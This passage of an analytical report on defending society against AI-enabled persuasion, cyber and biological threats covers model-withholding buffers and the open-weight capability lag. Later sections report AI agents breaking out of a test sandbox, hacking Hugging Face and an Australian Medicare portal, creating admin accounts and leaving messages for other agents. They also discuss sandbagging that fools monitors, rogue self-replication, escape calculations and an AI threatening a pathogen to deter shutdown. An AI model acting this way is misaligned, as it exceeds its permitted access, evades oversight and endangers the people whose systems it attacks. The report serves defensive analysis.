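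The second approver should therefore get the facts from a separate source and have enough time to think. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI's advantage came from producing many claims quickly, so a rule against approving large transfers on the day of the request might remove some of that advantage. A company can introduce such rules within weeks, and their effect doesn't fade as a video's does, though busy staff find ways around them. The rules also cause delays in a real emergency.

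The same checks can protect a data centre or a laboratory as well as a bank account. This matters because persuasion is one of several routes open to an AI that acts on its own. But the checks protect only the decisions an organisation has thought to cover. A retired person who moves savings at a fraudster's request usually has no second approver, although a bank can sometimes play that role by delaying a suspicious payment. Voters could not reasonably be required to get someone else's approval.

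### Why there is no patch for persuasion

Nobody can protect people against persuasion the way Google repairs a flaw in Chrome, by sending the same update to every copy and testing whether the old attack still works. A government can offer a video on how to spot manipulation, but each person has to watch, believe and remember it, and may reasonably object to the state training them in what to doubt.

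It is also hard to tell whether a defence against persuasion has worked. Researchers can test a software patch by checking whether the attacker's code still runs, but to detect a change in persuasion they have to compare the average opinions of large groups. Even with 1,216 participants in the second experiment by Orchinik and Rand, the result for the general warning on its own narrowly missed statistical significance. Outside an experiment there is no control group, and people persuaded by an AI will normally feel that they just changed their minds.

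A defence against persuasion can easily block true messages as well as false ones, whereas a software patch ideally blocks only the attack. If a warning makes people doubt an AI that is misleading them about housing, it may also make them doubt one that correctly tells them a vaccine is safe. Orchinik and Rand list this among the effects still to be tested. Warnings could also weaken another defence, corrective dialogue, which works by letting an AI change people's minds.

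The nearest equivalent to a software patch is a change to the model. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, while its ability to correct them stayed roughly the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even without that instruction, and belief in them fell by 14 points in conversations where the model was supposed to increase it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

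A developer can make such a change for all its users at once, so it is a good defence against people who misuse a company's chatbot. But it doesn't affect open-weight models that others have already downloaded, and it doesn't stop an AI from misleading people with carefully chosen true statements. The restricted GPT-4o still raised belief by almost 5 points.

### Do people resist persuasion anyway?

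Sceptics argue that people are already hard to persuade because they ignore most political messages, hold on to their existing views and distrust anyone who is obviously trying to convince them. If this resistance is enough, more persuasive AI will change little, and new defences are mostly unnecessary.

Their strongest point is about attention, and Hackenburg and his colleagues accept it. The participants in Hackenburg's studies were paid, and the political conversations in 2026 lasted a median of 14 minutes. Suppose a campaign could get 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot for that long. If each of them moved 13 points, the average opinion of all voters would shift by about a quarter of a point. Several months later, when only 1.9 points of each change remained, the average shift would be less than a twentieth of a point. Shifts of this size could still decide a very close vote, especially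 if the conversations took place the day before, but they are far from mass conversion.

The difficulty of getting people's attention protects them less against a chatbot they already use than against an unfamiliar one. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. A company that secretly slanted its own chatbot would already have an audience and could repeat its message for years.

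Prior belief was a weaker defence in the 2026 results. Among participants who at first opposed the position being argued, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human persuader. The debaters had picked issues on which they expected to do well, so people may be harder to persuade on questions such as abortion or religion. The effect later faded, which suggests that many people drift back towards their earlier views.

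Distrust helps some people resist AI persuasion. Across the four experiments on conspiracy theories, participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, which is mildly encouraging as more people gain experience with it. But distrust seems to need a trigger, such as a warning about motives. The fact that an AI had written the text was not enough to trigger it.

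The sceptics are probably right that one conversation with a stranger's chatbot will have little lasting effect on public opinion. The results support them much less on decisions that people make during or just after a conversation, such as a payment, a donation or a vote the next morning, because people act before the effect has faded.

### What has not been tried against current models

The main test of labels used fixed messages from a 2024 model, not conversations with a recent one. The inoculation experiments didn't involve a chatbot, so they can't show whether a trained person would still resist a persuader who answers every objection. Researchers usually measure how accurately detectors and signatures identify a file or an account, not how much they change what people believe. The evidence on two-person approval has a similar gap, and the useful test would have a current model try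 to persuade both approvers.

Researchers have tested warnings and corrections against newer models. The warning study used Grok 4.5, the most recent model in any of these experiments, and the corrections worked on people misled by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. In both cases, though, the researchers applied the defence within minutes of the conversation.

Outside researchers who want to design better defences also have little data to work with. The published set of transcripts from the 2026 experiments has 24 example conversations. AISI's rules keep most of the transcripts private, partly because they contain personal data and partly because somebody could use them to train a more persuasive model.

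## How much time does holding a model back give defenders?

AI developers sometimes hold back a whole model, much as AISI holds back its persuasion transcripts. If the first developer to build a model with a dangerous ability shares it only with defenders, the defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers have a model as capable. For example, a bank that gets the model in April might find the weaknesses in its payment system by May. If criminals don't have a comparable model until autumn, the bank has the summer to fix them.

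This head start ends when attackers can use a good enough model that has no effective safeguards, whoever made it. A careful company can avoid releasing such a model itself, but it can't stop a rival from doing so.

### The argument for adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument that governments should restrict access to dangerous models. She shares their worry about catastrophic attacks but thinks such restrictions can't work for long.

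A government can keep track of the leading developers, because the best models cost more to train every year and need enormous data centres. But reaching a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, as Bernardi and colleagues warn. According to Toner, a high-end gaming chip can often do what needed a world-class computing cluster a couple of years earlier.

She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in a large plot of land were enough. Real nuclear controls have been easier to enforce because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even so, these controls have required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out.

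To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers keep their newest models private for a while and that evaluators warn of an ability before it arrives, so that defenders can start work sooner. Much of that work doesn't involve AI. Her examples include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks to expect, planning how the economy would recover from one, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these only as a sketch because she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

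She also accepts that the buffer may be too short, either because several threats arrive together or because a new technique suddenly improves models that anyone can already download. Holding back new models doesn't protect against the second problem. Something like it has happened with persuasion, where extra training made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

### How long did the head start on Claude Mythos Preview last?

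Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). About 50 partners got access. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month and became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Digital Watch reports that AISI took this as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one family of models.

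On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards. That was 63 days after the Mythos announcement and 18 days after the warning, which suggests that outsiders can't easily predict how long a restriction will last. Soon afterwards, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide because the US government had decided to block foreign access, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026).

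The 63 days are how long the public waited for a model of this class from Anthropic, but attackers had to wait longer for one without effective safeguards. In July the best open-weight model was probably Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading US models. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) On "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the intruder can run any code. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

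On 14 August another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. The company said it would hold back the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Attackers could therefore download the model from about 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos announcement.

### Is GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos?

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and restricts its own strongest models, so it has an interest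 in this conclusion. But Nathan Lambert (2026), who criticises what he calls fearmongering about open models, also accepts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 reached the Mythos level.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks give a less clear answer. The figures in the table come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, CAISI (2026), The Straits Times, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by Alexander Barry of the research institute Epoch AI.

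| Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Several, released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3, released August 2026 | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

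The last two rows conflict on whether the head start on Mythos was over. If GLM-5.3 was four months behind, it matched the models available in late April, just after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. On Barry's measure it was six or seven months behind, so it matched older models that Anthropic and OpenAI had sold to the public by January or February, when neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 existed.

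The time gained probably depends on the task. AISI found GLM-5.2 further behind on long attacks than on separate tasks, though it considers the evidence on long attacks weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep put GLM-5.2 level with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different test. So defenders' head start with Mythos seems to have lasted less than five months for writing attacks on software flaws, and may have lasted longer for complete intrusions.

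Officials had roughly predicted this. In June, Andrew Strait of AISI said that open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). That implied an open model would match Mythos between September and November, and GLM-5.3 came slightly earlier. The same method gives a rough date for Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September with its strongest cyber features limited to selected testers. A lag of four to seven months would bring an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. Nobody can say when in that period it would arrive, which makes it hard for a company to plan a three-month repair project.

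### How safeguards extend the head start and an open-weight release ends it

When a model runs on its developer's computers, every request passes through them. The developer can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious behaviour, close accounts and fix safeguards that people have bypassed. It can also relax the limits for users it has vetted. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does this for security professionals, so the same model can help a bank's security testers with work it would refuse to do for a stranger. So a public release with good safeguards doesn't have to end defenders' head start.

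Suppose attackers find a new way round the safeguards once a month and the developer closes it after three days. The attackers can then misuse the model about 10% of the time. That might be enough for one well-prepared break-in, but it would make a long campaign much harder.

Some hosted models are less well protected. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's safeguards on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Attackers can choose whichever capable model has the weakest protection.

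An open-weight release removes these controls. The developer can still train the model to refuse, but AISI notes that anyone with the parameters can often easily reverse this training. Asking again is sometimes enough, as AISI's testers found when DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused some of their tasks. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques that failed against Claude. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. It also reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the hold, but the hold gave other defenders only 14 extra days.

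Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $850 could make about ten attempts with Opus or 700 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was considerably less capable on this test.

Safeguards might even slow down rival developers. A developer can train a new model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Fable. Since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, Fable's answers would contain few examples of hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on exploits. This is only a hypothesis, and if GLM-5.3 did nearly match Mythos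 a few weeks later, the obstacle can't have been very large.

### Does early access favour large firms?

The length of the head start depended on who you were. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview for 143 days before GLM-5.3 became available. A company that had to wait for Fable 5 had at most 80 days with a model of that class, and less if the suspension affected it. The firm in the earlier example, which needed 97 days to find, repair and install a fix, would have finished in time as a partner but not as an ordinary customer. (It could have started with weaker public models, which already find many flaws.)

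Z.ai used this inequality to justify its own release. Baptista and Chen write that the company wanted advanced defensive tools to reach open-source developers and smaller security teams, not just those chosen by a few closed-model companies. Some researchers have a similar complaint about OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives security professionals access to its cyber models. They say the limits on its tier for defenders leave defenders worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

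This argument has some merit. In July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. But giving more organisations access also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking its access, and these chances are independent, 50 organisations have about a 5% chance of at least one leak. With 5,000 organisations, the chance is over 99%. A developer can close a stolen account, so leaked access to a hosted model is less serious than theft of the model itself. A developer can therefore reasonably give thousands of defenders access to a hosted model, as OpenAI says it has, if it monitors how they use it.

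An AI developer can help the most overloaded defenders more by giving them finished patches than by giving them access to its model. The low share of open-source flaws repaired in Project Glasswing shows that a volunteer maintainer may get little benefit from a better way to find bugs. In November OpenAI said that its newest cyber model had built attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The Vanguard USA cites one report that the kernel's developers have patched all of these flaws and another that says only that OpenAI prepared patches.

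### Was the head start worth having?

In early October Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. After the PHP flaws and other serious disclosures later that month, he wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He added that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive and difficult period of repairs.

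One weakness of his comparison is that GLM-5.3 arrived after nearly five months of repairs, so its effects can't show what an equally capable model would have done before them. A month is also a short time for investigators to discover attacks and trace them to a model. But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch when GLM-5.3 came out. If a capable open model were enough to cause a disaster, those flaws gave attackers plenty of opportunity to cause one. The head start may have prevented a good deal of damage at the large firms that used it without being what kept the internet working.

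Once defenders' head start is over, attackers can use AI to turn security fixes into attacks, as an experiment at Epoch AI shows. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can appear there before Mozilla sends it to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study such fixes and build attacks from them. It succeeded against six recent releases of the browser. For about $1,000 of computing, it made an attack that could read a user's files and steal saved passwords as soon as the user opened a malicious web page. The attacker would still need to get people to visit that page, as Lambert points out. But until a fix reaches users, the attacker has a head start over them, and Mozilla can shorten it only by delivering its fixes sooner.

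### Which defences fit into the head start?

The table compares the response delays from earlier sections with a head start of four to seven months, or about 120 to 210 days. AISI cautions that its results apply only to cyber abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar lag for general ability, four to eight months, and Epoch AI put that lag at about four months in May 2026. The lag in biology or persuasion could still be quite different.

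| Defence | Response delay | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A company repairs its own code | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Volunteers repair open-source code | About two weeks for serious flaws with a patch, but most flaws reported by May had no known patch after 164 days | Only partly |
| Organisations install a patch | Median of 43 days, with many flaws never fully repaired | Yes, except for firms that lag behind |
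| Developers make a vaccine for a new pathogen | 326 days at the fastest, with a goal of 100 | No, because they can't start before the outbreak |
| DNA suppliers update their screening software | 10 months | No |
| A government requires DNA screening | 29 months in the United States | No |
| Schools install portable air filters | Up to a year | Only partly |
| Owners install ultraviolet lamps or better ventilation | Years | No |
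| A company requires call-backs and a second approver for payments | Weeks | Yes |
| A government trains the public to resist persuasion | Days to weeks to prepare, but the effect fades within weeks | Only if it repeats the training |

Holding a model back helps most in software, because defenders can use the time to search for flaws before anyone attacks. Vaccine developers could use it to prepare prototypes for likely virus families. At Pfizer's pace in 2020, design, preparation and early human trials take 198 days, so a seven-month head start would be just long enough to get a prototype through early trials, but four months would be too short.

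In biology, defenders' time to prepare may also have started long ago. Toner cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and concluded in 2025 that the buffer for that ability had already begun. Every measured lag is far shorter than the 29 months that the American screening rules will take. Governments that want screening or cleaner air to be ready in time therefore have to start work based on a forecast, before any developer has a model to hold back.

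For persuasion, extra months help an organisation that uses them to change its payment rules, but do little for voters. A public awareness campaign that ends in June will have lost much of its effect by a November election, even if nobody releases a more persuasive model until October.

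## What changes when the attacker is the AI itself?

Holding a model back protects people only from attackers who don't have it yet. It doesn't protect them from the model itself, which is already running on its developer's computers. A lead over other developers doesn't help either, because the threat comes from the developer's own model.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Hugging Face was therefore probably defending itself against a more capable model than any it could use.

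An AI can do this without wanting power. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which agents routinely tried to cheat on the hardest tasks. It argues that training rewards models for solving problems by any means they can find, or at least for convincing people that they have. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for what happened in July. Some of the tasks it had set were impossible, and the agents looked for material that would help them pass.

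Defenders have one advantage against an AI that they lack against a criminal with a downloaded model. If the AI runs on its developer's machines, the developer can switch it off. But the developer first has to notice that something is wrong, and then find every running copy.

### How long OpenAI took to notice the attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the test environment to keep the agents off the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

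| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff trace it to the hacking test but advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume with new restrictions |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
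| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins to contain them |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving this family of models |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the attack to recognise its own agents, and another nine to switch off the last version. On 17 July it even contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July.)

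Better sensors alone would not have solved the problem, because the alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack. Staff investigated it and let the test continue, perhaps because one expects to see hacking in a hacking test. In late May, a team had also noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent leaving messages for other agents. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

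OpenAI restricted the compromised service within about a day, much faster than most organisations patch vulnerabilities. But agents were online again the day after the tests resumed, through a different, previously unknown flaw.

Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already set up. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator rights. Responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The agents had also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An AI trying to stay hidden might use such credentials to interfere with alerts like the one that started OpenAI's response.

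Hugging Face did better, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. This is encouraging because the company used a weaker model than the attacker's. But the attacking agents were trying to pass a test, and an AI trying to keep its access might have been much harder to remove.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore leaves out the June alert and the shutdown, which matter most for judging how fast a developer can respond.

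### The 84 days before Australia heard about the Medicare breach

On 18 June another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

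Nobody noticed the breach for 54 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing old agent activity. OpenAI told the government 30 days later, on 10 September, which was 84 days after the breach (83 by Australian dates). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it had spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts".

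The warning then moved slowly through the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for tips from the public, and the agency that runs Medicare first saw the message almost 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on the fifth day, and the prime minister's office heard about it on the ninth.

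Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI did. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's systems missed the breach, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing records of what it describes as billions of runs. Such a review can uncover past harm but comes too late to stop an attack in progress.

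A law requiring OpenAI to send a first warning within three days of discovery would have been an easy way to cut the 84 days to 57. The 54 days without detection are harder to shorten, and they would have been disastrous if the agent had been doing damage that becomes permanent within hours.

Two incidents are too few to estimate a typical delay. They probably also make detection look faster than it is, because undiscovered breaches aren't recorded.

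### Could an AI spread beyond its developer's reach?

A developer can't switch off copies of its model that are running on other people's computers. In 2024 METR described how this situation might arise, in its "rogue replication" threat model. Copies would get out through theft, an open-weight release or the AI's own efforts. They would then earn money, for example through fraud, and use it to pay for computers to run more copies. METR found no decisive obstacle to the copies becoming numerous, and thought the authorities would struggle to shut them down if they were spread over many hidden groups of machines. The threat model concerned future models, since those of 2024 were not capable of this.

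The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested some of the abilities involved, including passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI reports that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of these tests, and that two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep running there. AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to.

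A model that can do each step of replication may still fail to replicate. Suppose replication takes five steps in a row and the model manages each one 60% of the time. It then completes all five in only about 8% of attempts. If failed attempts have no consequences, 20 independent attempts give it an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, so its chance of replicating depends heavily on whether a failed attempt alerts anyone. UK AISI designed the tests mainly to rule replication out, because a model that can't do the steps probably can't replicate.

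In October 2026, Anthropic tested the whole sequence on internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 and stronger models could fully replicate in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many steps but struggled to complete the sequence. Anthropic expected them to complete it by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate.

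There are good reasons to doubt that such copies would get far yet. Anthropic removed obstacles that a real device might have, and it expects the spread to be slow. The models best at breaking in are also the hardest to copy, because they need expensive chips whose owners would probably notice someone else using them. Smaller models fit on more machines but are worse at getting into them. But Anthropic points out that the copies couldn't be switched off from one central place. Ordinary malware fails on devices its author didn't plan for, whereas an AI might work out how to get in.

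Slow spread would help defenders a great deal, for the same reason it does in an epidemic. Suppose each copy takes over one new device every 20 days. If owners and internet providers remove a copy after 10 days on average, each copy produces an average of 0.5 successors and the population dies out, even if nobody ever has a complete list of infected devices. If removal takes 54 days, which is how long the Medicare breach went undetected, each copy produces 2.7 successors and the population grows.

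Even if defenders removed every running copy of an open-weight model, anyone who still had the file could start it again. Devices that no longer get security updates would be as easy to take over the second time.

### Can defenders trust the model that helps them?

Defenders increasingly use AI to find flaws and write patches. After the July attack, OpenAI used its own models to look for weaknesses in its most important systems. This makes sense against human hackers, but if the attacker is a model, defenders may be relying on that same model, or one with similar training, to report the weaknesses it could exploit.

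A bad patch is easier to catch than a flaw the model doesn't report, because an engineer can read and test the patch before installing it. AISI has studied a related behaviour called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. It found that some models can sandbag when told to, subtly enough to fool automated monitoring. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model that had reasoned about underperforming on its own initiative.

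That is reassuring about the models of 2025, though the search could miss a model that didn't write its reasoning down. The detection methods also worked less well on a larger model doing a complex task. One difficulty is that an honest mistake looks much like a deliberate one, and a model makes more honest mistakes when the work is hard, as it is when searching a big program for flaws.

Defenders can test whether a model hides flaws by planting some themselves. If the model withholds a random 10% of the flaws it finds, and it finds 20 planted ones, there is an 88% chance that it withholds at least one of those. But a model that recognised the planted flaws could report all of them and hide others. AISI notes that models can sometimes tell a test from real use.

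A second model from another developer is probably a better check. Suppose the first model hides five flaws and the second finds 80% of all flaws. On average, only one of the five would stay hidden, but all five could if the two models tend to hide or overlook the same flaws.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a safer assistant. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did in the same kind of simulation. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its own routine cyber tests. These reports are a reason to limit what a model can change without approval, though neither shows that a model would sabotage a defender's work.

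Hugging Face's experience shows that defenders can also depend on what AI companies allow their models to do. Its security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, according to the news site The Record. The team used an open-weight model instead. Open-weight releases end defenders' head start over criminals, but here one also gave a defender a tool that no AI company could withhold, from a developer with no connection to the attacker.

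Dependence on an AI can also make people reluctant to shut it down. If a hospital's network relies on a model to spot intruders and repair flaws, shutting the model down leaves the hospital less protected against other attackers. Bernardi and colleagues include increasing reliance on AI decision-makers in their examples of threats, as a way people could gradually lose control. A hospital could prepare by keeping a simpler system ready and practising the switch to it, much as it tests its emergency generator.

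### Does the weakest domain decide?

An AI might use its cyber, biological or persuasive ability to escape human control. How much each defence matters depends on whether the AI needs to succeed in only one of these areas or in several. In an invented example, its chances of success are 10% in cyber, 5% in biology and 30% in persuasion, each independent of the others.

If the AI needs only one of the three attacks to succeed, containment holds only when all three fail, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 60%. If the AI needs all three to succeed, its chance of success is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.15%.

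| | Containment holds if any one ability is enough | Containment holds if the AI needs all three |
|---|---|---|
| Original chances | 60% | 99.85% |
| Cyber chance halved | 63% | 99.93% |
| Biology chance halved | 61% | 99.93% |
| Persuasion chance halved | 73% | 99.93% |

If the AI needs only one of the three abilities to break containment, the weakest defence matters most. Perfect software security would raise the chance of containment only to 66.5%, and halving the AI's chance of succeeding at persuasion would raise it further. If the AI needs all three abilities, perfect security in any one domain would be enough to contain it. Halving its chance of success would help equally in every domain, so defenders should start with whichever is cheapest to improve.

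In the second case, the domains work like the layers in Lohn's model of computer defence. Lohn points out that, for a given average failure rate, the defender is worst off when all the layers are equally strong. Three layers that each fail 15% of the time, the same average as here, would all fail in 0.34% of cases, more than twice as often as the uneven set.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because a model that is very good at one of these abilities is likely to be good at the others. At the extreme, any AI that could succeed at the hardest route could also succeed at the easier ones. Containment would then hold in 70% of cases if one ability were enough, and in 95% if the AI needed all three. So requiring all three abilities protects people much less than it would if the abilities were independent, in which case containment would hold 99.85% of the time.

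With the original chances, the probability that containment would hold through ten independent attempts is less than 1% if one ability were enough, but 98.5% if the AI needed all three.

A real escape would probably fall in between. An AI that persuades an employee to rent it a server still needs the technical skill to move there, while one that breaks into a company's network may need no human help at all. Persuasion may also be less useful for escaping than the public's vulnerability to it suggests. The AI has to persuade particular people who have access, and call-backs and second approvals can protect them much better than anyone can protect voters. The 30% might therefore be the easiest of the three figures to halve.

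### Why biological ability is more useful as a threat

The calculation treats biology as a way out, but a pathogen does little to keep an AI running. It could even harm the AI, which depends on people to run power stations and replace broken chips. An AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason not to release one, at least until machines could do that work. (This reason would not restrain an AI that was indifferent to its own survival, or one that followed a terrorist's instructions.)

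If an AI can't use biology to escape, the chance of containing it rises from 60% to 63%. Biology matters more than this small change suggests, because an AI might threaten people with a pathogen to stop them from switching it off.

An AI would find it hard to make such a threat credible. It would have to convince officials that the pathogen existed and that somebody would release it even after a shutdown, since otherwise switching the AI off would end the danger. That requires a human accomplice or control of a laboratory's equipment, so the AI would first have to succeed at persuasion or hacking.

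But officials might hesitate even if they thought the threat was probably a bluff. If they thought there was a 1% chance that a shutdown would cause a million deaths, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives, and most governments would want to investigate first. If they took 30 days and the number of copies of the AI doubled every 10 days, there would be eight times as many to remove by the time they decided.

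Biological defences could therefore help to contain an AI even though they don't act on the AI itself. DNA screening would make the pathogen harder to obtain, and stored respirators and cleaner air would reduce the number of people it could kill. Officials who trusted these defences would have less reason to delay shutting the AI down.
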